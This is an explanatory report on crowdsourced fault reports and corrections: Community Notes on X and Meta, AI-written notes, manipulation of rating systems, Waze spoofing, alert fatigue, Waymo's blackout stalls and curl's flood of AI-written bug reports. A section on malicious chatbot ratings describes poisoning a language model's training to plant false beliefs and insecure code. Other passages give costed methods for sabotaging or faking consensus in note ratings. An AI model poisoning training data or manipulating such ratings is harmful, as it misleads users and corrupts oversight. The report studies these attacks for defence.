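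Two Meta features reduce the harm from delay. Meta can add a note to identical or nearly identical posts if contributors agree, so one correction may cover many copies of a fake picture. It also notifies some people who reposted the original, commented on it or requested a note. However, a note does not limit how widely Meta's software shows the post.

Outsiders know much less about how well Community Notes work on Meta's platforms than on X, because X publishes its ratings and Meta does not. For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes published in the month before the American midterm elections. About a quarter concerned politics, and some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its professional fact-checkers to flag. But many added unnecessary context or opinions instead of checking a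 fact. Truong and colleagues report that Meta publishes only about 6% of the notes people propose.

In September 2026 Meta began testing the programme in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation, had warned in March that community notes depend on active contributors and work best where civil society is strong. Contributors ideally need independent news organisations to cite. In a country without them, many people may notice a false claim but have no source that both sides accept.

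### When an AI program writes the note

X has allowed AI programs to propose notes since September 2025, but people still rate them. By September 2026, the number of notes reaching "helpful" status each day had risen by 86%. The largest contributor is X's own Community Writer, which Miller and colleagues describe as using versions of X's Grok model to research and draft notes. In June 2026, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that raters found helpful.

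Users still do much of the detecting. The AI programs choose from lists of posts that users have flagged, either directly, by requesting a note, or indirectly, for example by asking Grok whether a post is true. X maintains four of these lists, which require different amounts of evidence, so comparing them shows the effect of investigating posts on less evidence.

| List | What puts a post on it | Posts per day | Median age of the posts | Share of posts with a helpful human-written note that it includes |
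|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, with the strongest demand | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 53% |
| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70% |
| XXL | One indirect signal | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73% |

The largest list includes three times as many of the posts that people successfully corrected as the smallest list does, and its posts are seven hours newer, but it is 57 times as long. Volunteers could never investigate 24,000 posts a day, but a program can discard most of them and research the rest. In June, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes, submitted about 40,000 and had about 3,600 rated helpful.

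In R Street's seven months of data, X published 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes, or 15.8% and 5.7% on political subjects. The programs choose their own posts, so these figures don't compare equally difficult cases. But *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test that Miller and colleagues summarise, also found that AI notes were better than the human average after adjusting for how many people had rated them. More recent results are less impressive. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, estimates that about 9% of X's own AI notes reach "helpful" status, counting notes the program later deleted.

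The programs' most common mistake is writing notes for posts that don't need them. When raters marked an AI note "not helpful", they gave this reason 50.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for human notes. In one case, a program accurately explained where a cartoon character came from, but the post was a joke. R Street estimates that volunteers spent about 6,900 hours on AI notes they considered unnecessary.

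AI programs also struggle with events that have just happened. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a program DiResta built to correct rumours about the 2026 midterms. Many local government websites block automated visitors, so the program often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official had already published. People remain essential for posts about recent events. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 30% had notes only from people, and 42% had notes only from AI.

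These programs change what X learns from its users. A volunteer who writes a note may know something the company doesn't, for example because they were at the event in the video. A user who asks Grok whether a post is true contributes only a suspicion, and a model that X runs writes the explanation. DiResta reports that six accounts operated by X wrote 55% of all helpful notes in September 2026, and argues that the company has taken back much of the power it meant to give away.

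Raters can still reject false notes written by X's Community Writer, but they are a weaker check on omissions. If the program fails to recognize a certain kind of hoax, all six of its accounts may miss it, leaving raters no note to reject. X could watch for this by tracking which posts only human writers correct.

### Does agreement silence the truth?

The most serious criticism of bridging is that it withholds correct notes on the subjects where people most need them. During the 2026 election for mayor of Los Angeles, influencers used changing vote totals on the Associated Press website as evidence of fraud. The Associated Press, the governor of California and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. DiResta recounts that both people and AI programs submitted notes, but none passed.

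Before the midterms that November, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, looked for posts on X that made false claims about the elections. X had displayed notes on only 13 of the posts and missed 93.1% of the false claims, according to eNCA's *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). This figure doesn't measure how often the agreement rule kept a note from being displayed, since some posts may never have had a note to rate. Truong and colleagues cite a study that better separates unwritten notes from undisplayed ones. Among misleading posts that had an accurate note written for them, X never displayed the note on 74%.

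Defenders reply that people trust the notes because X is so reluctant to publish them. In Asterisk's interview *The Making of Community Notes*, one of the designers said they wanted notes that people who normally disagree would all find helpful. A newspaper's correction may not persuade someone who thinks newspapers lie, but a note their own side has approved might. DiResta accepts this argument despite the failure in Los Angeles. If X published every note with a large majority behind it, the larger camp could label its opponents' posts at will, and the smaller camp would soon ignore the labels.

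The evidence for this reply is weaker than it appears. People trust notes more than simple warnings that a post is misleading, but Laprevotte attributes this largely to the explanations in the notes. Professional fact-checkers can also explain why a post is wrong. To test the value of agreement itself, researchers would have to show people the same explanation with and without a statement that both sides had approved it.

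Still, a high threshold is reasonable for a label that millions of people will see under somebody else's post, but X should not use the same threshold for every action. When a note has strong support from one side, X has good reason to ask more people on the other side to rate it, or to check whether an election office has published a correction. Better writing may also help. The higher success rate of AI notes on politics suggests that some human notes fail because of their tone. Raters were also less likely to criticise AI notes as argumentative or as opinion.

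The absence of a note is weak evidence that a post is accurate. Most notes are not published, and agreement is nearly impossible on some subjects, so a post may have no note because it is accurate or because one side refused to accept the correction.

### AI failures that suit bridging

Bridging could work well for AI failures that many people can examine but judge differently depending on their views. If a chatbot gives a slanted answer about immigration, only people who dislike its conclusion will complain. An operator could show the answer to raters from both sides and act first on the faults that both recognise. The same approach could help with refusals, which some users see as censorship and others as sensible caution. The operator would need permission to share the conversations and enough ratings from each rater to estimate their viewpoint.

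Bridging would be useless for a passenger who sees deep water ahead of a driverless car, because nobody else can rate the report and even ten quick ratings would arrive too late. Other people also can't rate a physician's report that an AI scribe has recorded the wrong dose. Bridging would add little to reports of a crash or a missing file, since people's views hardly affect whether they see one.

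The algorithm is most dangerous when used for faults that affect one group more than others. Suppose a speech recogniser works badly for people with a particular accent. They rate it poorly and everyone else rates it well, the same pattern as note A. The algorithm would treat the difference as a matter of viewpoint and discount it, although the people with the accent are right. For such faults, an operator should use the betting test from the previous section, which looks for the one-sided complaints that bridging removes.

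## False reports and coordinated manipulation

A report's likelihood ratio is easiest to use when false alarms are honest mistakes that happen at a fairly steady rate. Someone who sends false reports on purpose can choose when, where and how many to send, so last month's false alarm rate may be a poor predictor of today's.

The passenger in the earlier example reported 30% of missed hazards and raised a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless situations, so one report raised the chance of a hazard to about 3%. Suppose pranksters send false reports in another 0.5% of harmless situations. The likelihood ratio falls from 300 to 0.3 ÷ 0.006 = 50, and the chance of a hazard after a report falls to about 0.5%. Using the figures from the flooded street example, slowing down is worthwhile only when that chance is above about 1%. A car that calculated this correctly would therefore no longer slow down after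 a single report, even an accurate one.

### What people gain from a false report

A false report can make a system act, stop it from acting, or make real reports less believable. The examples in this table are invented.

| Motive | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prank | Someone reports a crash on an empty road | Drivers take a pointless detour |
| Revenge | A customer whom a restaurant threw out reports its website as a scam | A browser blocks the site |
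| Commercial advantage | A company's staff vote down accurate complaints about its product | The fault stays hidden |
| Politics | A candidate's supporters rate a correct note on the candidate's post as unhelpful | The note never appears |
| Sincere opinion | A reader checks only the posts of politicians they dislike | One side's errors get more attention |

Sending many obviously fake reports can serve any of the first four motives, because staff who keep finding fakes will take the next real complaint less seriously.

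The motive also affects which defences work. A prankster may give up if false reports take ten minutes each to send, but a company or political campaign can pay people to send them. Penalties won't deter sincere reporters with skewed opinions, since these people don't think they are doing anything wrong.

### Partisans as fact-checkers

Many contributors to Community Notes tend to judge their political opponents' posts harshly and rate their notes as unhelpful. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* reports that party often predicts these judgments better than the content does.

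But the posts they flag are mostly misleading. According to MIT Sloan, professional fact-checkers examined 57 posts that early contributors had flagged, and in 86% of cases at least one of the professionals agreed that the post was misleading. This is a lenient test, since the other professionals may have disagreed.

Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, showed 2,380 Americans a feed of true, false and entertainment headlines and asked them to flag the false ones and explain why. More politically motivated participants directed more of their flags at the other side's headlines, yet they distinguished true from false at least as well as everyone else. In data from Community Notes, more politically motivated users also contributed more. One explanation is that partisans have a political reason to flag any claim from an opponent, and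 a false claim gives them accuracy as a second reason.

An operator that excluded partisans would therefore lose many accurate reports. But it needs partisans from every side, because each group may overlook its own side's errors. It also shouldn't expect the two sides to receive equal numbers of flags. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi et al., 2026) cites a study in which Republicans' posts attracted more flags than Democrats', and neither biased raters nor the mix of users could fully explain the difference.

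A greater worry is that a small share of raters do most of the rating. Nudo and colleagues examined about 184 million ratings and found that roughly 20% of raters had supplied 80% of them. The busiest raters were more polarised than the rest and kept returning to notes about the same people's posts. When the researchers reran X's code without some of these raters, the set of published notes changed markedly, and the outcome often depended on a few dozen people. This result doesn't suggest that those people were dishonest, but a few dozen manipulators in the same position could do a lot of damage.

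### Blocking correct notes

Truong and colleagues tested sabotage by running X's published code on 20,000 invented notes and 10,750 invented raters. They knew which notes deserved publication because they had created them. They then had some of the raters rate poor notes honestly but mark down good ones.

The code published only unhelpful notes once about 12% of raters were saboteurs who acted separately and attacked every good note.

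X's code filters out saboteurs by dropping raters whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. In a simulation, the filter worked well while saboteurs were fairly rare, but at about 12% they began to determine the outcomes, so their ratings matched and the filter kept them.

Coordinated saboteurs targeting one side's notes had to make up about 20% of raters to block all of that side's good notes. The share of targeted notes that the code published fell from about 20% to about 1%, while the other side's notes were unaffected. The attack was easier when honest raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by political side. Depending on the combination, saboteurs making up 5% to 19% of raters could block 90% of the good notes they targeted.

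These percentages are hard to apply to X. The simulated saboteurs always knew which notes were good, and real ones wouldn't. Sabotage by 12 per cent of X's 1.3 million contributors would also take about 156,000 people. But the simulated saboteurs were no more active than other raters, so a smaller group that rated constantly might do as much harm. The accuracy of published notes on vaccines suggests that X is not close to a general breakdown, but it is weaker evidence on whether someone is blocking notes on a particular subject.

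An operator could look for a sudden fall in the number of published notes that favour one side. It would need to judge which side each note favours without using the algorithm under attack, because the attack makes that algorithm's estimates less accurate.

Blocking one particular note takes far fewer people. Laprevotte simulated attacks on 10,000 published notes using a reconstruction of X's main scoring model. One hostile rating from an established account was enough to take down 24.4% of them, and ten accounts could take down 82.9%. Real notes are probably harder to take down, since the reconstruction omits some of X's filters and the simulation had no users defending the notes.

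### Faking agreement between opponents

Bridging protects against a crowd from one side. Selvam and colleagues studied whether a small group could get around it with accounts that only appear to disagree. In their simulation, 100 such accounts came to look as though they held views across much of the political scale.

The researchers then used X's data from January 2025 to estimate how many extra ratings would push each recent note over the publication threshold. Among notes with at least ten ratings and a below-median score, up to 10.7% could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings. The figure was 7.0% if the fake accounts could imitate only the range of views achieved in the simulation. No note with a score low enough for the "not helpful" label could pass with fewer than ten extra ratings.

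Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30.50 per note, which covers $30 for a month of phone service for ten accounts and 50 cents for the time spent rating. A group could spread the cost of its accounts over many notes, but X looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together.

The estimate covers only the core of the scoring system and assumes that nobody else rates the note during the attack. But a published note attracts readers, and their ratings may take it down again. The cost could also be lower than $30.50, because the method behind the estimate doesn't always find the smallest number of ratings that would work.

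X's other safeguards include recalculating scores without the most active 0.1% of raters and requiring at least four favourable ratings from each side. The second rule does little to stop accounts that already pose as both sides.

As part of this research, X added a check that scores each note using only the ratings X requested from contributors. If this score differs too much from the note's score based on all ratings, X withholds the note. Although attackers can choose which notes to rate, they can't control whom X asks. If X asked a random 1% of contributors, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, raising the cost to about $3,000 per note.

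This check is a clever defence because it still lets anyone rate any note, but it needs enough requested ratings, which can be scarce. Of the 11,498 notes that only Laprevotte's rule added in one comparison, just 635 had enough ratings from randomly chosen contributors to grade. Four of the seven researchers who proposed the check also work on Community Notes, so an independent test would be useful.

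Meta tries to protect its version of Community Notes from manipulation partly by controlling who can join. Contributors need an account more than six months old, and Meta admits them gradually and at random from a waiting list. Meta also says requiring a unique phone number helps deter fake accounts. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* reports that Meta had detected no manipulation by March 2026. The Board still doubted that the safeguards were adequate, partly because AI agents make it easier to create and run many accounts.

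The Board advised Meta to start by leaving out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, until data showed that its safeguards worked. It also asked for a report every six months on how Meta chose countries. In its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, Meta agreed to implement that recommendation "in part", promising to consider the Board's criteria and to discuss the form of the reports.

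### Fake crashes and traffic jams

*Exploiting Social Navigation* (2014) showed that a group of fake drivers could simulate traffic jams on Waze and change the routes the app recommended. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (2015), Wang, Wang and colleagues found that one fake device could put a crash, hazard or road closure on the Waze map at any of the more than 50 places they tried. They used empty roads, usually in the early morning, and stopped if a real Waze user came near.

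A fake event stayed on the map for about half an hour unless two users in a row said it was "not there". That rule works well on busy roads but not on empty ones, where nobody is around to object. It could also let two dishonest users delete a real hazard.

Google Maps displayed the fake events too, without checking them. A driver who saw the same crash in both apps might have thought that two sources had confirmed it, when both had relied on one false report.

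Fake traffic jams on Waze were harder to maintain where there were real drivers. The app's estimate of traffic speed favoured the larger group of cars, so the fake cars had to outnumber the real ones.

These experiments are more than ten years old, and Waze may have fixed the weaknesses since. They are still relevant to driverless cars, because a fleet that avoids a street after one report of a flood could be vulnerable to the same trick. A single false report would delay passengers by a few minutes, but someone who repeated it every half hour could keep the cars out of a neighbourhood all day.

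### Malicious ratings of a chatbot

Some companies use people's ratings of a chatbot's answers to train its next version, so a dishonest rating can affect the answers other users get. Honest ratings can also reinforce bad behavior, such as flattery, but a malicious rater can choose which behavior to encourage.

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested this on small open models. Their attacker was an ordinary user who could write prompts and rate the answers but had no direct access to the training data. In one experiment, 10% of the 2,000 training examples promoted false claims about imaginary things, such as an animal called a "wag". The model chose the false claim in 5% of two-option questions before this training and in up to 65% afterward.

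The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false answer 34% of the time before it was trained on any malicious examples. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73% of the time. A company with millions of honest users therefore can't assume that their ratings will outweigh a few hundred malicious ones.

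The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. At first it returned to its original answers about the imaginary things and the financial news. Even in a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Code was a worrying exception. With just 200 malicious examples among 2,000, 60% of the model's programs included the security flaw that the attacker had promoted.

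The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that checked only overall ability would probably miss the attack. Hillel and colleagues could not test the safeguards of commercial chatbots, and it remains unclear how well the attack would work on a much larger model.

### The price of each defence

| Defence | What it makes harder | Cost to honest reporters |
|---|---|---|
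| Proof of presence or use | Fakes from far away | Loss of privacy, and no channel for a bystander without the app |
| Rate limits | A flood from one account | Silences the person who meets the fault most often |
| Reporter history | Fakes from new accounts | Newcomers count for little |
| Corroboration | Lies by one person | A lone witness has nobody to confirm the report |
| Delay | A short burst of false reports | Immediate warnings arrive too late |
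| Penalties | Repeated abuse | People who are unsure may keep quiet |

Wang and colleagues proposed proving presence by having phones confirm that they have been near one another. Fake phones can't be near real ones, so they form an isolated group that software can detect. But the operator then has to keep records of who was near whom. A button inside a driverless car provides some of the same proof more simply, although people on the pavement can't use it.

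Rate limits are easy to set up but may remove the best evidence. The sleep specialist who sent many of the hospital's comments about its AI scribe would soon have reached a strict limit. An attacker could get around the same limit by opening more accounts.

A reporter's history is harder to fake, but operators often judge it by how often the reporter agrees with other people. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) trained a model to predict 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users, then discarded feedback from users who disagreed with the model too often. This removes some vandals but could also remove a pharmacist who keeps marking down confident, dangerous advice that other users like. X's filter has a similar weakness, and the simulations showed that it stops working when saboteurs are numerous enough to decide the outcome. Checking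 a sample of each person's reports against independent evidence would be fairer, but it takes staff time.

Penalties should require evidence that someone lied, since honest people are often wrong, as the phishing studies showed.

A defence against one attack can make another easier. Under X's main model, one established account could take down 24.4% of published notes. Adding Laprevotte's precedent rule would reduce that to 5.6%, but five such accounts could then promote 17.7% of unpublished notes, up from 4.0%.

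Requiring a note to pass even without one of its supporters would reduce the 17.7% to 11.9%, but it would also nearly halve the number of extra notes and cut the median time saved to about ten minutes. The rule as tested also gives no weight to people who began rating after Laprevotte calibrated it, which excludes both newly created fake accounts and all honest newcomers.

### The lone witness

The simplest defence is to ignore a report until a second person confirms it. Suppose each person who sees a real hazard has an independent 10% chance of reporting it.

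| Number of witnesses | Chance of at least one report | Chance of at least two reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% |
| 10 | 65% | 26% |
| 50 | 99% | 97% |

Requiring a second report hardly reduces the chance of a warning on a busy street, but on a quiet street with ten witnesses it eliminates more than half of the warnings the operator would otherwise receive. An attacker can meet the requirement with a second account, which Selvam and colleagues estimate costs about $3 a month, but an honest person alone on the street has no second witness.

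Ignoring new reporters causes similar harm. A bystander who sees a driverless car heading towards a hole in the road has probably never reported a problem with a driverless car before.

The operator can protect this person by limiting the effect of a single report rather than ignoring it. One unconfirmed report could still make a nearby car slow down, but closing a neighbourhood to the fleet or changing a model's training should require confirmation from unconnected people or an independent sensor. The operator could then respond quickly to a true report without letting a false one have much effect.

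This works only if the limited response can reveal a real hazard, which it won't if the car's sensors can't detect it. Operators should therefore keep the reports they don't act on and investigate a random sample of them, including some from new accounts. Otherwise they can't know how many true warnings their defences have caused them to miss.

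## Alert fatigue and the sorting of reports

Enough honest reports can also overwhelm an operator. Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users, and 1 in 10,000 of them files a report each week. If each of those 100,000 reports takes three minutes to read, reading them all takes 5,000 hours, a full week's work for 125 people.

If 2% of reports describe real faults, a reviewer who reads 800 reports a week will find 16 that do, and 49 false or trivial reports for each of them.

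A small shortage of staff soon causes long delays. If 100,000 reports arrive each week and a team can read only 90,000, the backlog grows by 10,000 a week. After ten weeks the team has 100,000 unread reports, and a new one waits about eight days for its turn.

Hiring more reviewers would clear the backlog, but each new reviewer would still read 49 useless reports for every useful one. That can cause *alert fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to warnings because many of them are false or trivial.

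### Experiments with false alarms

In one form of alert fatigue, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect, people who have had many false alarms respond more slowly to the next one or ignore it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested this in four experiments with 256 people. The participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers varied how many containers were faulty, so that the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%.

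In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. When 90% of the alarms were false, participants responded to about 16% of all alarms by the end. When at least 70% were true, they responded to almost all of them. Ignoring the unreliable alarm was sensible because a missed fault and a needless response lost the same number of points. It would be much less sensible in a real plant, where missing a fault can do far more harm than responding needlessly.

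The effect was much smaller when participants could check the container's readings. Checking became the most common response, even when 90% of the alarms were false, and doubling the effort it took made little difference. But when participants had an extra task, those who faced 90% false alarms went back to ignoring most alarms. A reviewer therefore needs a quick way to check a report and enough time to use it.

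These were short laboratory sessions, but other experiments show a similar pattern. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined data from 22 studies. For every ten-point rise in the percentage of alarms that were true, people obeyed about seven percentage points more of all alarms without checking and checked about five points fewer. The second figure is less certain because only three of the studies had data on how often people checked alarms.

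People can also trust a poor warning system too much. According to research cited in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007), including a review by Wickens and Dixon, people may keep depending on an aid when its reliability falls below about 75%, even though they would do better to ignore it.

This figure measures how often the aid is right overall, including when it correctly gives no alarm, so it isn't a suitable minimum for the accuracy of users' reports. The passenger in the earlier example was right in about 99.9% of situations, but only 3% of their reports were correct. If at least 75% of reports had to be correct, one company would also have had to remove the phishing button that helped it find 252 large campaigns.

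### Alarms in hospitals and control towers

Hospitals have far more experience of alert fatigue than AI companies do. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, and the audible ones averaged 187 per bed per day. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false.

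Many of the true alarms weren't useful either. Of 168 that correctly detected a dangerous fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Missing an alarm can be fatal, though. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that no staff on the unit recalled hearing.

The evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make staff slower to respond to later alarms. Bonafide (2015) observed 36 nurses for 210 hours and found that they responded more slowly when the same patient had recently had many alarms that needed no action. A later, larger study at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia used 551 hours of video of 100 patients. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time*. The number of alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours made no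 difference to how quickly nurses responded.

The nurses responded faster to the most dangerous alarms. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) gives typical response times of 1.2 minutes for potentially lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for everything else. Nurses responded in 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 when they had more than two. They took 11.7 minutes when the child's family was in the room and 6.3 when it wasn't, perhaps because they expected a parent to call them if something was really wrong. If so, they were using the family as a sensor, which is reasonable only if the parent knows what to look for.

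*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff confirmed severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones after 132 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the median for severe alarms but about 21 seconds to the median for less severe ones. The researchers could not tell which alarms were false. In interviews, staff also described alarms that nobody answered because each person assumed someone else was responsible.

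Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. Of these, 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no slower to respond to true ones, and they often acted before the warning came. But in a survey of 26 controllers for *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024), 73% said that false alerts increased their workload.

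Experienced staff can therefore maintain their response to severe alarms, at least when they can recognise them. A hospital monitor makes a different sound for a severe alarm, and a controller can check the radar. A reviewer with 800 written complaints has no such cue unless the operator provides one.

### Many cars with the same question

Staff can also fall behind when they give every warning their full attention. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but they sent so many requests at once that staff fell behind. Some cars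 waited in the street for an answer and added to the gridlock.

SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled and that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. Waymos delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. The surge also slowed answers on the hotline for police and fire crews, who had the most urgent reasons to call.

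A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each of 1,000 cars sends one question every ten hours, and each answer takes a person 30 seconds. Answering them takes 50 minutes of work an hour, which one person can just about manage. If a blackout makes every car send a question every ten minutes, the same fleet needs 50 people.

The cars sent staff largely the same question for the same reason, so one answer about the power cut could have helped hundreds of them. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages. A Stanford CIS commentary points out that some of the stalled cars were also blocking others. Staff who answer questions in order of arrival may therefore tell a car to go when it can't move.

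Waymo told city officials in March 2026 that it had given its hotline staff more training and was creating a system to prioritise problems. It would not tell them how many cars it had for each remote worker or when it would increase its capacity to respond, so outsiders can't judge whether it is ready for another blackout. When streets flooded in November 2026, a passenger waited about 30 minutes for staff to move a stopped Waymo, according to the AI Incident Database's *Waymo passengers*. An operator should at least reserve separate staff for passengers and emergency crews, so that routine requests from cars don't delay responses to either group.

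### Emergency calls about sleeping passengers

A machine's uncertainty can also create work for people outside the company. If a passenger is still asleep when a driverless taxi arrives, remote staff try to wake them over the speakers and check on them through the cameras. If the passenger doesn't respond, company rules often require staff to call 911.

TTNews' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* reports 99 emergency calls about sleeping passengers in Austin during Waymo's first nine months there. If the caller can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, dispatchers treat the passenger as a possible heart attack patient. Only about 3% of the calls end with a trip to hospital.

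The calls can still be reasonable. By the formula used for the flooded street, calling at a 3% chance of an emergency is worthwhile if missing a real one does more than about 32 times as much harm as a needless call, which is probably true of a heart attack. But the taxi company makes the call while the city pays for the ambulance, so the company has little reason to reduce false alarms.

Better information would help more than a higher threshold. If the camera clearly shows the passenger breathing normally, the company could send one of its own workers to knock on the window. It already pays people to close doors that passengers leave open. It should still call 911 at once if staff can't see the passenger breathing.

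### Users who are asked too often

Users can also tire of reporting. The employees in the phishing study did not, but many products ask for feedback far more often than that company sent test emails.

A physician who sees 20 patients a day and must say after each appointment whether the AI scribe made a mistake may, after a few weeks, click "no mistakes" just to close the window. This is worse than leaving the question unanswered, because the hospital will count the click as evidence that the note was accurate.

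The hospital could instead ask about one note in ten, chosen at random. Each physician would get two questions a day, and 100 physicians would still provide 1,000 answers in a working week. If they answered carefully, the hospital could estimate an error rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points. Physicians should always have a button for reporting other problems, since random sampling will usually miss a rare mistake.

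### The flood of reports at curl

The small team that maintains curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has faced a flood of security reports. Unlike ordinary users, the people who report security flaws in curl usually go looking for them, but AI has made such reports easy for almost anyone to write.

During 2025, the curl project received so many worthless AI-written reports that its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several ways to stop them. LWN, a news site about free software, describes these attempts. The project used a form to ask people whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People who were banned could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough. At the start of February 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports.

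The junk had largely disappeared by spring, but Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. Of these, 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, roughly the same share as before the surge in junk. Developers of other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend. Ending the rewards may have reduced the junk, but AI tools were also improving, so it is hard to say how much it helped.

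More accurate reporters don't reduce a team's workload if there are also many more of them. By May, curl was receiving four to five times as many reports as in 2024, according to a post quoted in Willison (2026). If about the same share were confirmed as vulnerabilities, the number of flaws to fix and the number of reports to reject both grew by that factor. Stenberg also complained that AI-written reports now ran to hundreds of lines, so each report took longer to read.

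Stenberg (2026) then announced in *curl summer of bliss* that curl would accept no vulnerability reports, even by email, for the whole of July 2026. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an almost immediate sense of relief. The maintainers took time off and returned to features they had neglected, and several other projects followed curl's example.

Curl belongs to a vulnerability-numbering scheme whose rules require an answer to some critical reports within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that the organisation above curl in the scheme could handle an emergency, and none arose. The backlog the team had feared did not arrive in August. Curl received seven reports in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability of low severity, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. But by early September, Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026* described an "extensive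 queue" that included more real vulnerabilities.

The break seems to have done little harm, although nobody can rule out that attackers used a flaw that someone would have reported in July. It was a reasonable choice for a small team that might otherwise have lost people to exhaustion. But a company whose cars are on the road can't close its reporting channels for a month, and even a volunteer project could keep a narrow channel open for flaws that attackers are already using.

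### How to sort reports

*Triage* means sorting reports by urgency and credibility before anyone investigates them. Immediate warnings, such as a passenger's report of deep water, should skip the queue. The operator can first group duplicates among the rest. If the chatbot's 100,000 weekly reports form 30,000 groups, and reviewers read one report from each, the work falls from 125 full-time weeks to about 38.

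The operator should group reports by what happened as well as by how people described it, because two AI-written reports of the same flaw can look very different. It should also keep every original report, since the betting test for groups of users counts them all. But duplicates are not always independent evidence. If ten people ask the same AI model to look for flaws in a program, all ten may report the same nonexistent flaw.

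Next, the operator's software should attach its own records to the report, such as the model version, the time and any error messages. This gives the reviewer something to check the report against, which greatly reduced the cry-wolf effect in the chemical plant experiments. If the records show that a car stopped for a pedestrian before the passenger complained of a near miss, the reviewer may be able to settle the complaint in seconds.

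A reviewer can score each report for *severity*, which is how much harm the fault would do if it were real, and *credibility*, which is how likely it is to be real. These scores should be separate, because a dangerous but doubtful report can get the same combined "priority" score as a trivial one.

| | Probably real | Probably not real |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | Act now | Check now, and take cheap precautions |
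| Minor | Fix in the normal schedule | Set aside, and read a random sample |

The operator, rather than the reporter, should set the severity score. Stenberg has complained that "every report is labeled critical", and a label applied to every report doesn't help the operator sort them.

Reviewers can estimate how many reports of real faults the sorting has missed by reading a random sample of the reports it set aside. Suppose they read 1,000 out of 70,000, which takes 50 hours. If three describe real faults, the whole pile probably contains about 210 such reports, although the number could easily be anywhere from 40 to 600. If none do, the pile could still contain as many as 210.

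If only one report in the pile describes a deadly fault, a sample of 1,000 has a 1.4% chance of including it, so the operator should also read every report in it that mentions an injury or a serious danger, however doubtful the report seems.

The operator should reply to people who report faults. An automated system can tell them whether the fault is already known, under investigation or fixed, and let them object, which also helps correct sorting mistakes. For example, someone told that their report matches "car slow to leave junction" can reply that the car was rolling backwards.

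### Why a workload limit drops severe faults

A busy team may read reports in order of credibility until it runs out of time. Suppose it can read 20,000 a week, and one report says that the chatbot recommended a deadly combination of medicines. The operator has never seen this happen, so it gives the report a 3% chance of being right. In an ordinary week, 15,000 reports are rated more credible, so the team still reads this one.

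Now suppose that an update moves a popular button, and another 10,000 people complain about it, all truthfully. The report about the medicines then has 25,000 reports ahead of it, so nobody reads it, although it is as credible and serious as it would have been a week earlier.

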